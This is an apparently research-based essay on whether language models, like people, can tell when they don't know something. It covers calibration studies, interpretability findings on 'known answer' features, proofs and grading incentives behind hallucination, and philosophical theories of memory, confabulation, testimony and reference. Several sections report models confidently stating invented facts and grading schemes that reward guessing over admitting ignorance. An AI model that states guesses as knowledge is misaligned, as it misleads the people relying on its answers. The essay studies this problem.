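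People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). As questions get harder, people's confidence falls less than their accuracy, which produces both errors. This explanation doesn't depend on vanity or anything else specific to people, so models could show the same effect.

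### Giving people and models the same questions

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues argued that language models "mostly" know what they know. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes findings of this kind, in which models gave well-calibrated scores on multiple-choice questions and learned to predict, before seeing the options, whether they knew an answer. It also reports that post-training made GPT-4's answer probabilities less calibrated, possibly because reward models score confident answers higher.

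These early results concerned a model's internal probabilities or scores that researchers obtained under special conditions. Chatbot users usually see only the model's text, and models that state their confidence in words or numbers mostly overstate it.

Sun and colleagues asked five models the same kind of questions they asked people. The models overestimated their chance of being right by between 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) and 60 (GPT-3.5), and they were most overconfident when they were least sure. When GPT-4o was completely sure, it was about as accurate as equally sure people. But when its confidence fell by 10 points, its accuracy fell by about 25, whereas people's fell by about 5.

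Sun and colleagues suggest that a person who sees the name of a Roman emperor may realise that they know little about Roman history, while a model has no mechanism for noticing what its training left out. The experiment doesn't show this, because it measured answers and stated confidence but not the processes that produced them.

Cash and colleagues found more mixed results. In one of their studies, 110 people answered 22 trivia questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Four chatbots each took the same test 100 times. People and chatbots predicted their scores before the test and estimated them afterwards. The last column shows how well confidence in individual answers separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

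| | Average score out of 22 | Predicted before | Estimated after | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly underconfident, and its confidence was the best guide to which answers were right. The human result was only 0.50, but random guessing would give a score of 11, and people apparently knew almost none of the answers, so their confidence had little knowledge to reflect. They did recognise how little they knew, since their predicted scores were close to their actual scores.

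In another of these studies, people and chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. Both people and ChatGPT got about 12 right. People's estimates of their scores became more accurate after the task, but ChatGPT's estimate rose from about 13 to 16. Gemini got fewer than one right on average but afterwards estimated 14. Cash and colleagues suggested that people have a unique ability to learn from their own performance, perhaps because of mnemonic cues. Their trivia results don't support this, because both Claude models' estimates became more accurate after the quiz and people's didn't.

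Michael and colleagues tested 11 models without a human comparison group. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, and they showed the same hard-easy effect as people. In one test, the models guessed the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age they had reached, and estimated the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. When the margin was one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it was 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%.

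On this test, the confidence of five models trained to reason before answering matched their chance of being right much more closely than that of six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5% and their chance of being right was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the chat models. Michael and colleagues compare this to the finding that people become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. Unusually, a model can see from each question in this test how difficult it is, so noticing that one has forgotten a particular actor's name may require a different ability.

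### Does a model know what it knows, or which questions are hard?

People may have privileged access to their own thoughts, which would let them judge their own knowledge better than an observer could. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses this access to distinguish judging one's own mind from judging someone else's. A model could appear to have this access by recognising that few people, or few models, would know the answer to a question.

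In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 frontier models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, to test whether each model has insight into its own knowledge. If so, a model that says it knows the date of an obscure battle should be more likely to get it right than a model that says it doesn't. But once Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed.

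The models seemed to agree on which factual questions were hard, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they reported that they could not answer it. Mathematics looked like an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve each problem before indicating whether they could.

This is the strongest evidence here that models lack something like Hart's feeling of knowing, but it is limited to models' yes-or-no answers about themselves. Models trained on similar text may also know mostly the same facts, leaving few differences for such a test to detect. Moran and Whiting didn't test people, whose confidence may also depend largely on how hard a question looks.

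### How a familiar name can release a false answer

Researchers can look inside a model for signs of missing knowledge that don't appear in its answers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified features in Google's Gemma 2 models that became active almost only for names the model could recall facts about, and others that became active almost only for names it couldn't. When the researchers strengthened a "known" feature while asking about a made-up athlete, the model became more likely to invent an answer.

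Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features associated with being unable to answer appeared to be active by default whenever a user asked something, and unfamiliar names made them more active. A familiar name activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the first set and let the model answer.

Researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it said basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise, it apologised and didn't answer. After they artificially activated the model's "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in some cases chess.

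The same mechanism can fail without researchers interfering. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he hadn't written. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model apparently couldn't recall any of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model declined to answer. A person might similarly recognise an actor's name and wrongly assume that they know the actor's films.

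This is the kind of mechanism Sun and colleagues thought models lacked, but it tracks whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the particular fact. It is also only part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues had to make large changes to the features' activity to get these effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

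Other models may not decline to answer by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, including many about events after its training data ended. The model answered 30% correctly and 51% incorrectly, and declined to answer 19%.

The model declined only questions about the later events, nearly all of which mentioned a year. It never declined any of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the 1968 Best Actor Oscar, which went to Rod Steiger. The model seems to have learned to be cautious about recent dates rather than to recognize when it doesn't know the answer.

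Kazei also changed the model's internal state to make it more or less likely to decline. Pushing it toward declining made it begin most of its previously false answers with words typical of a refusal, but only about a third of these became actual refusals. Pushing it toward answering turned most refusals into false answers and left correct answers correct. Whether this model declined to answer therefore depended only partly on what it knew.

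### Letting a model decline

In the main experiment of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers. They measured the model's confidence in its choice, then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. They told the model to choose this option if no answer was clearly right.

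The less confident GPT-4o was the first time, the more often it declined to answer the second time. Its confidence predicted this about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

Kumaran and colleagues then changed the confidence signals inside Gemma 3 27B. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the questions with the largest reduction in confidence they tested, and 7.0% with the largest increase. The table shows these results as shares of all questions. For comparison, it includes Qwen3-1.7B's results on Kazei's questions, which were different and open-ended.

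| Model and condition | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, had to answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | Not allowed |
| GPT-4o, could decline | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, confidence lowered | 19.8% | 13.7% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, confidence raised | 49.9% | 43.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, open-ended questions | 30.0% | 51.3% | 18.8% |

The Gemma experiment shows that internal confidence can affect whether a model answers, not just correlate with it. But the signal was far from perfect. When GPT-4o could decline, its wrong answers fell by about 23 percentage points, but its right answers fell by about 34. It answered far fewer questions without becoming much more accurate on those it did answer.

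The wording of the instructions also mattered a lot. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold, their first set of instructions had almost no effect until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 made Gemma decline more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4% of questions even when given the option.

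These studies came out in 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't measure how often the newest models make things up. They also show why a single "hallucination rate" can mislead. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of the papers they reviewed defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. If a researcher counts "I don't know" as a failure, a cautious model can look as unreliable as one that invents an answer every time.

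### Why pretraining leads to false answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, describes a test in which the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper explains why pretraining can cause such errors even if every sentence in the training data is true.

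The explanation starts with the simpler task of telling true statements from plausible false ones. A model can do this by treating a statement as true if it gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the false share of a model's output is at least about twice its error rate on this task. A model that can't tell which of two birthdays is right will therefore make errors when it has to state one.

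Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. Learning a thousand people's birthdays won't help a model work out someone else's, so if it hasn't learned that person's birthday, any date it gives will almost certainly be wrong.

Facts that appear only once in the training data help to estimate how often people will ask about facts that don't appear there at all. Suppose someone catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the catch. By a method that Alan Turing developed, the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, people will probably ask about many birthdays that don't appear there.

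For birthdays, the proved lower limit on the model's error rate is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose birthday question appears with an answer exactly once. There are 364 wrong dates for each person. The last term, δ, measures one way the model's probabilities can fail to match its training data. The limit holds with at least 99% probability when the facts are random in this way.

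If s is 20% and there are 100 million examples, the middle two terms come to about 2%. The model's rate of false answers must then be at least 18% minus δ. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better by adjusting its probabilities.

A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" much more often than that phrase appears in its training text, which makes δ large. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list of facts and declined every other question would make no errors. The proof therefore applies to models that closely imitate their training text, so it doesn't show that every chatbot must make things up.

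### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but the tests developers use to compare models mostly discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing an invented detail.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 70 correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first leaves the other 30 blank and scores 70. The second guesses and scores 77.5 on average, so it looks better even though it makes an average of 22.5 false claims. If developers use such scores to choose and train models, they favour guessing.

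Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3). If a model is 60% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. The expected score is zero at 75% and 0.6 points at 90%. In the test of 100 questions, the first model would still score 70, but the guesser's average would drop to 10.

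Students guess on exams that don't penalise wrong answers, and in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander argues that models do much the same. As *Worth Reading* (2026) summarises his argument, training rewards correct answers but doesn't penalise wrong ones, so it doesn't favour admitting ignorance over guessing.

This describes exam-style grading better than it describes pretraining. When the next word is uncertain, pretraining rewards a model for spreading probability across the possible answers, as in the example of "Canberra" and "Sydney", rather than for picking one. The problem arises when the program has to turn those probabilities into a single birthday.

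A second objection is that the phrase "shameless guess" implies that the model knows it is guessing. Students who bluff usually know that they are bluffing, but patients who confabulate don't, and a model could resemble either. GPT-4o's confidence was low for many of the questions it later declined, so it had some information that its earlier answers were guesses. But when a familiar name wrongly activates the "known answer" features, the model may give a false answer with little warning signal, so the word "guess" fits that case less well.

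### Capacity or incentive?

Developers could stop models from making things up by rewarding them for admitting ignorance, if incentives were the only cause. But if models had no information about what they knew, such rewards would only teach them to decline whole categories of questions, as Qwen3-1.7B seems to have learned to do with recent dates.

Much of the gap seems to come from incentives. How much the same model makes up can vary widely with its instructions. In Kim and colleagues' tests, most confabulations disappeared when an instruction invited "I don't know" as an answer. GPT-4o also declined more than half of its questions when given the option, mostly those on which it had been less confident.

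Training may also improve the signal itself. Kazei tested whether small models' internal states before answering helped predict if the answer would be right, compared with using the question's wording alone. On two sets of trivia questions, adding Llama 3.2 3B's internal state improved these predictions by 21–25 percentage points, much more than adding Qwen3-1.7B's did. Llama 3's developers had trained models to decline questions they had been answering confidently but wrongly, while the reports on the other models described no similar training. The models differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the training caused the difference.

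Incentives don't explain everything. GPT-4o withheld many right answers when it became cautious, and Moran and Whiting found no sign that frontier models' statements about their knowledge reflected anything specific to each model. A better scoring rule can't make a model decline a false answer if nothing inside the model distinguishes that answer from a true one. Kim and colleagues found that internal signals were more useful than a model's words for detecting its most persistent errors. This suggests that models don't use some of the information they have, but not that they always have enough to detect their errors.

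People have similar trouble telling when they do not know something. They were wrong about a fifth of the time when they were completely sure, and, like models, they guess on exams that give no credit for a blank answer. Most of the measured differences between people and models are therefore differences of degree, and some models did better than people.

Some language models already use internal confidence to decide whether to answer, so being a language model doesn't prevent a system from telling when it doesn't know. The argument that models can't do this therefore fails the fourth test. The narrower claim that people have access to their own particular knowledge and models don't is still open.

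Hart's method would be a good way to test this. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often recognise facts they couldn't recall. Researchers could ask people and models which of the facts they couldn't recall they would recognise in a list of answers, before showing them the list. They could then check whether each person's or model's predictions were better than predictions based on how hard everyone else found the question.

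## Does it matter that a model never witnessed what it reports?

Maria's grandmother walked across the new Sydney Harbour Bridge as a girl. Maria has only heard the story, and a language model has learned about the opening from text. All three can produce the claim "The bridge opened in 1932", but only the grandmother can do so because she was there. If remembering an event requires having been there, a model answering from its weights never remembers one. But people also learn most of the history they know secondhand, as Maria did.

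### Remembering as a link to the past

In a 1966 paper called "Remembering", the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out what became known as the causal theory of memory. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote its three conditions. Someone remembers a public event, such as a car accident, only if:

1. they now represent the event, within certain limits of accuracy;
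2. they observed it;
3. their experience of it produced a state in them, or a series of states, that helps to produce the present representation.

The state in the third condition is a memory trace. Martin and Deutscher use the example of a man called Kent to show how it must link an experience to a later account. Kent has a car accident, and a second accident wipes out his memory of the first. In one version, a hypnotist then makes him believe he was in an accident, and by coincidence the description fits the first one. Kent's account is correct, but his experience played no part in producing it, so he isn't remembering. In another version, Kent had told his friend Gray about the accident before losing the memory, and Gray now tells him. The accident did lead to Kent's account, but only through Gray, and Kent can repeat only what Gray tells him. Martin and Deutscher say that he isn't remembering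 in this case either.

Martin and Deutscher did not require the memory trace to be in the brain. They imagined creatures who receive a metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. While connected to the box, the creatures remember as we do, without asking it questions, and Martin and Deutscher accept this as remembering. By contrast, a student who burns a chemistry formula into his palm with a hot needle, and reads it by touch in the exam, doesn't remember what was in the textbook. He remembers only what he wrote on his hand, although the causal chain never left his body.

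### Remembering as reliable construction

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian thinks that remembering an event doesn't require a link to that particular event. In his simulation theory, remembering is a kind of imagining. *Naturalism and Simulationism in the Philosophy of Memory*, by Andonovski and Michaelian, describes the 2016 version of the theory. Under it, a person remembers an episode if a properly functioning "episodic construction system" produced their representation of it while aiming at an episode from their own past. The system functions properly if it tends to produce accurate representations. It may use a trace of the event, but it can also build an accurate picture entirely from other information, such as memories of similar events.

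Andonovski and Michaelian cite brain-imaging studies in which remembering and imagining engage the same networks, and patients with amnesia who also have trouble imagining new scenes. They also point to memories that contain material missing from the original experience. Sutton and Windhorst describe a case of this kind that is awkward for the causal theory, which requires a memory to derive from the original experience. A witness sees a crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. Someone she trusts tells her it was green, and later she remembers it as green. She gets the color right only because of what she was told, after her own experience had left her with the wrong one.

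The best objection to the simulation theory comes from Bernecker's *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (2017). If nothing connected a memory system's output to past experiences, it would be a remarkable coincidence for that output to reliably match the past. This shows that a reliable system needs some causal contact with the world, but not that every memory needs contact with the event it is about. Someone who has spent twenty Christmases at the same house could reconstruct one she has forgotten from the other nineteen and be right about most of it.

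### Can a confabulation be true?

Most of the medical definitions that Bernecker quotes require a confabulation to be false. He rejects this requirement, as does Michaelian (2016) in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, because the same confabulatory process can produce both true and false accounts. For example, a patient who has lost all access to facts about his own life might happen to give the right number when asked his age. He produced that answer in the same way as his wrong ones, so it would be odd to call it a memory just because he was lucky.

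They disagree about what is wrong with the process. For Bernecker, an apparent memory is a confabulation if it doesn't depend on what the person earlier experienced or thought. He imagines Jane, who is depressed and remembers everyone she meets as unfriendly, even people who were kind. Jane correctly remembers Jennifer as unfriendly, and their meeting helped cause the memory, but she would have had the same memory if Jennifer had been charming.

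Michaelian argues that people confabulate when an unreliable process produces the memory, and misremember when a reliable process gives a wrong result. His example of misremembering is the false memory of theme words in the word-list experiments.

A third definition, by William Hirstein, adds conditions about the speaker's state of mind. As Bernecker reports it, a person confabulates if they confidently claim and believe something ill-grounded, don't know that it is ill-grounded, and should know. Bernecker objects to the last condition. In one study, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of tights tended to pick the pair on the far right, then praised its knit or sheerness. They could not have learned by introspection that its position had influenced them.

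Bernecker also tries to show that a confabulation can come from a reliable process. People who have seen a picture often remember a little more of the scene than it showed, and they are usually right about what lay beyond the edge. He counts this as confabulation, which is hard to accept, because healthy people do it all the time. Earlier in the paper, he lists it among the processes a genuine memory can go through.

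### Applying the definitions to a model

These definitions are about people remembering their own experiences. To apply Bernecker's definition to a model, we have to substitute the training text for the earlier experience. The question is then whether the model would have answered differently if the text had been different.

Researchers can test this dependence more directly in models than in people. Bernecker suggests testing it indirectly, by changing a cause and seeing whether the effect changes. The study of the reversal curse came close to such a test with Daphne Barrington and other invented celebrities. The models could name them only because the researchers had put those names in the training text, and would presumably have learned different names just as well.

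The table applies three definitions to four answers a model might give from its weights. It assumes the model is usually right about famous bridges and usually wrong about the birthdays of obscure people.

| The model's answer | Confabulation as false memory | Bernecker | Michaelian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date for the bridge, learned from many texts | No | No | No |
| Wrong date for the bridge, learned from a joke website | Yes | No | No |
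| Obscure person's birthday, guessed correctly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obscure person's birthday, guessed wrongly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row matters most for the comparison with people. Marcus argued that a model's true and false statements come from the same process. Bernecker and Michaelian would accept this for guessed birthdays, where a correct answer is only a lucky confabulation, but could reject it for the bridge, where the correct answer depends on what the texts said and comes from a process that is usually right.

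The model that called Harry Shearer British resembles Jane. If it tends to call entertainers British regardless of what it has read about them, it will be right about the British ones, but only by luck.

Michaelian's definition is harder to apply, because it isn't obvious what counts as one process. A model may recall well-known facts far more reliably than obscure ones, as Gemini 3 Pro did with facts from Wikipedia. If we count all its answers from the weights as coming from one process, that process may be reliable overall, in which case even a wild guess at a birthday is misremembering. If we count guessing and recall as separate processes, the guess is confabulation again.

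The two theories also differ on cases where a model generalises. Suppose it has read that Anna Berg is a councillor in Oslo but has never read what language she speaks, and it answers "Norwegian". This answer doesn't depend on any text about her language, but the method is reliable. In a person, too, we would call this a reasonable inference rather than remembering, and people often make such inferences without noticing.

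### Where the theories stop applying

Under Martin and Deutscher's second condition, neither a model nor Maria can remember the opening of the bridge, because neither observed it. But Maria does remember the fact that the bridge opened in 1932, and the causal theory can cover this if we drop the requirement to have observed the event. Bernecker applies his version of the theory to facts as well as experiences. He describes Jill, who once learned that Kennedy was assassinated in 1963. Her friends then trick her with convincing evidence that it was 1964. Bernecker thinks she still remembers that it was 1963 but no longer knows it, because she can't rule out 1964.

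A model could have memory traces even though it keeps no separate record of each text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the dominant view of human traces is now much like Hinton's, with memories held in the connection strengths of a network instead of in separate records. Sarah Robins objects that nothing in such a network singles out which event a person is remembering. A possible reply is that the pattern of activity during recall is distinct, even if the storage isn't. Both the objection and the reply apply equally well to a model's weights.

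Michaelian's theory is harder to extend to language models. In 2022, he dropped the requirement that a remembered episode come from the person's own past, so someone could in principle remember their grandparents' experiences in the Second World War. On this version, even Maria could remember her grandmother's walk across the bridge. But Andonovski and Michaelian present it as a theory of how a particular human system works, not of what any possible creature would need in order to remember. It therefore doesn't settle the question for language models, though its description of memory as plausible construction fits them surprisingly well.

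### Facts that people learn from others

People learn almost everything they know about history, and much of what they know about science, from others. Philosophers call this testimony, a term that covers books and newspapers as well as witnesses in court.

Philosophers disagree about what testimony does, much as they do about memory. Preservationists think that memory stores information and returns it, while generationists think that it constructs something new. The philosopher Tyler Burge took a preservationist view of testimony in "Content Preservation" (1993). He argued that testimony can carry knowledge from one person to another much as memory carries forward the earlier steps of a long proof, without adding to the reasons for believing them. On a strict version of this view, a speaker can't pass on knowledge they don't have.

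Jennifer Lackey's counterexample, in *Learning from Words* (2008), is a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils come to know things about evolution that she doesn't believe. Lackey concludes that a speaker's statements must be reliable for others to gain knowledge from them, but the speaker need not know or believe them.

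If Burge is right, we have to settle whether a model knows anything before we can say whether it passes on knowledge. Lackey's view lets us skip that question, because a model could play the same role as her teacher. I find Lackey's example persuasive, but it doesn't justify trusting everything a chatbot says. Her teacher sticks to the textbook, while a chatbot may state a date it guessed as confidently as one it learned.

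Bernecker's test helps to distinguish these cases. If the bridge had opened in 1931, newspapers and encyclopedias would have printed that date, and a model trained on them would probably repeat it. The model's answer therefore depends on the event, much as Maria's does. When the model guesses a birthday, the person's real date of birth has no effect on the answer. The same can happen when people fill in a forgotten detail of a story. Since both people and models can make claims of either kind, the test doesn't neatly separate one group from the other.

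### Do a model's words refer to anything?

A more radical objection is that a model isn't talking about the bridge at all. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to imitate their messages so well that it can replace one of them in casual conversation. But when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never encountered the things the words are about.

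This is a claim about what a system can learn. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) observe in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that Bender and Koller didn't directly consider whether such a system could still produce meaningful language. Mandelkern and Linzen take up one part of that question, whether a model's words refer to things in the world.

They first imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and then a student called Luke who texts the same sentence. Luke has heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only in a one-sentence article that made this false claim. The proof was Kurt Gödel's. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though he has never met Peano and the only substantial thing he believes about him is true of someone else.

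The explanation comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. Similarly, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when they call an elm a beech, they still say something false about that tree. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the words in a model's training text have the same kind of history. They argue that if a model's words don't refer, the reason must be that the model isn't part of the community in the right way, not that it lacks experience of the things it writes about. They don't claim to have proved that the words do refer.

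Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history isn't enough to determine what it refers to. Kripke wrote that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from, and it is an open question whether models can intend anything. Ostertag also gives an argument that doesn't rely on Kripke. Water contains oxygen, so oxygen was present whenever people used the word "water" for water. The word's history therefore leads back to oxygen as well as to water, and something else must explain why it refers only to water.

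That objection works against the view that history alone is enough for reference, but something other than an intention could supply what is missing. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, accepts that models have no intentions and argues that their design serves the same purpose. Kripke needed intentions because people can take a name they have heard and use it for something else, as when someone names a pet after Napoleon. Koch argues that models can't do this, because developers build them to keep using words as the training text does.

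ChatGPT's claim that Gary Marcus has a chicken named Henrietta may have come from information about another Gary, just as Luke's belief about Peano was true of Gödel. Yet Marcus, like everyone else, took it as a false claim about Gary Marcus. If the name in the answer had referred to nobody, the answer could not have been false, any more than the pattern in the sand could be. A critic could reply that readers supply the meaning, but then models don't make false claims about the world, and the usual complaint about hallucination needs rewording.

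Mandelkern and Linzen end by imagining Izzy, a person in nearly the same position as a text-only model. He has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the world is a screen on which he can read and send messages. If he gradually learned to write sensibly, most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The example shows that a lack of sensory contact doesn't by itself prevent reference, but it leaves open whether models are like Izzy in other respects, since he has a human brain and presumably human desires.

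### Models that see and act

Bender and Koller's argument concerned systems trained only on text, but many current models also take images. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (2024) counts such extensions among the developments that take the debate beyond its classical form. In the exchange with Koch, the philosopher Mitchell Green objected that a language model can't see a beach ball in front of it and describe it as red. A model with a camera can do this. Koch agreed that the models of the time couldn't, but he didn't think this limitation affected reference.

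Images help with some claims more than others. A model can use a photograph of the Sydney Harbour Bridge to check how many arches it has, without relying on anyone's description. But an ordinary photograph of the bridge doesn't show when it opened, and no photograph of Canberra shows that it is the capital. For those facts, a person and a model that can process images both depend on testimony as much as a text-only model does.

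Tools make a bigger difference, because they let a model be the first to report something. Suppose a model runs a program that crashes, and twenty messages later it writes, "It crashed on the first run." No human told it about the crash. The model stored information about the error message while reading it, and that information helped produce the later statement. This looks a lot like Martin and Deutscher's third condition. Whether the model "observed" the crash is debatable, but it is no longer true that models never have first-hand contact with what they report.

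The contact usually doesn't last, because the conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the model saved a note and reads it the next day, it can recover only what it wrote down, like the student with the formula on his palm. A system that fed its stored internal states directly into later conversations would be closer to the creatures with the metal boxes, and nothing about language models rules out such a design.

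### What a witness can add

People still have an advantage because they can check claims against what they have seen and be the first to report an event. If someone tells Maria that the bridge has two arches, she can reject this because she has seen the bridge. Her grandmother can report something that nobody ever wrote down, such as what the crowd near her was singing. Every chain of testimony about an event has to begin with someone who perceived it or an instrument that recorded it. A model with only text can repeat such reports, combine them, or draw conclusions from them, but it can't supply the first one.

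People use this ability constantly. Over dinner, they say that the café was closed or that Ben was late, which they know because they were there. The argument therefore does better on the second test than the claim that people know the sources of their general knowledge.

However, while people can check present facts by looking, they usually have to check claims about the past against other memories or records. Bernecker gives the example of someone who remembers putting a key in a drawer, opens the drawer and finds it. This proves that the key is there, but not that she put it there. If she asks a friend who was present, she is relying on the friend's memory instead.

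The argument also has difficulty with the fourth test. It holds for a model that has only text, but the same kind of network can report things at first hand if it has cameras and tools. And it has little bearing on the date of the bridge or the capital of Australia, which nearly everyone states without having witnessed anything.

### The sense of having been there

Maria's grandmother has correct information about the day, but she also feels that she is going back to something she lived through, and a camera wouldn't give a model that feeling. Endel Tulving, who introduced the idea of episodic memory, called this feeling autonoetic ("self-knowing") consciousness and came to regard it as the distinguishing feature of episodic memory. *Memory GAPS* (2024), which asks whether Tulving's framework can also describe how language models remember, quotes him on "the individual's subjective awareness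 of remembering".

Philosophers disagree about whether even episodic memory needs this feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions patients who seem to remember events from their lives without the usual sense that the events happened to them. Martin and Deutscher imagined a painter who believes he has invented a scene but has actually painted one he saw as a child, down to the details. They thought he was remembering it, although it didn't feel like a memory to him.

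People can state a fact from general knowledge without autonoetic consciousness, the feeling of reliving a past event. Tulving thought that a different, simpler awareness accompanies semantic memory. If a model lacks autonoetic consciousness, it may be unable to remember in Tulving's full sense, but it could still produce a factual claim in the way people usually do.

The feeling of remembering may matter more for claims about one's own past. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several proposals about its purpose, all still speculative. It might make people certain enough of a memory to act on it, or help them tell remembering from imagining. Johannes Mahr and Gergely Csibra suggest that it serves a social purpose by letting people take responsibility for what they say about the past. When Maria's grandmother says "I was there", she is asking to be believed on her own authority, and she can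 be blamed if it turns out she wasn't.

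## Does either aim at truth?

If Maria's grandmother had made up her walk across the bridge, people could blame her, because someone who tells such a story is supposed to try to get it right. Many critics think that a language model never tries to. They call its true answers "bullshit" as well as its false ones, using a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

### Frankfurt's bullshitter

In his 1986 essay "On Bullshit", Frankfurt argued that a liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter pays it no attention. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the passage in which he says that bullshit need not be false. According to Frankfurt, the bullshitter always tries to hide what he is up to.

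Fisher (2024) sets out Frankfurt's view as four conditions:

1. Bullshitters are indifferent to whether what they say is true.
2. They are indifferent to what their audience believes.
3. They intend the audience to think that they are not bullshitting.
4. Nobody can bullshit and lie at the same time.

Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. He doesn't know whether this is true (the town may just have a lot of natural resources), and he doesn't care whether anyone believes it, as long as they think he is sincere.

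In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit, which they define as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is "hard" bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead people about what they are up to, as the politician does, and "soft" if not. One of Frankfurt's examples seems to be soft. Fania Pascal told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She had no idea how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to deceive him about that.

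Hicks and colleagues are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to say anything true. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it intends to produce convincing text. True sentences are often likely ones, so it will be right more often than chance, but a student bluffing through a seminar will be too, without aiming at truth. On this view, ChatGPT's answer to a question about the capital of Australia is bullshit whether it correctly says "Canberra" or wrongly says "Sydney".

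"ChatGPT is bullshit" is more tentative about whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. It argues that ChatGPT's function is to sound like a person with beliefs, and that if a function can count as an intention, ChatGPT intends to mislead people about what they are talking to.

### Does indifference need a mind?

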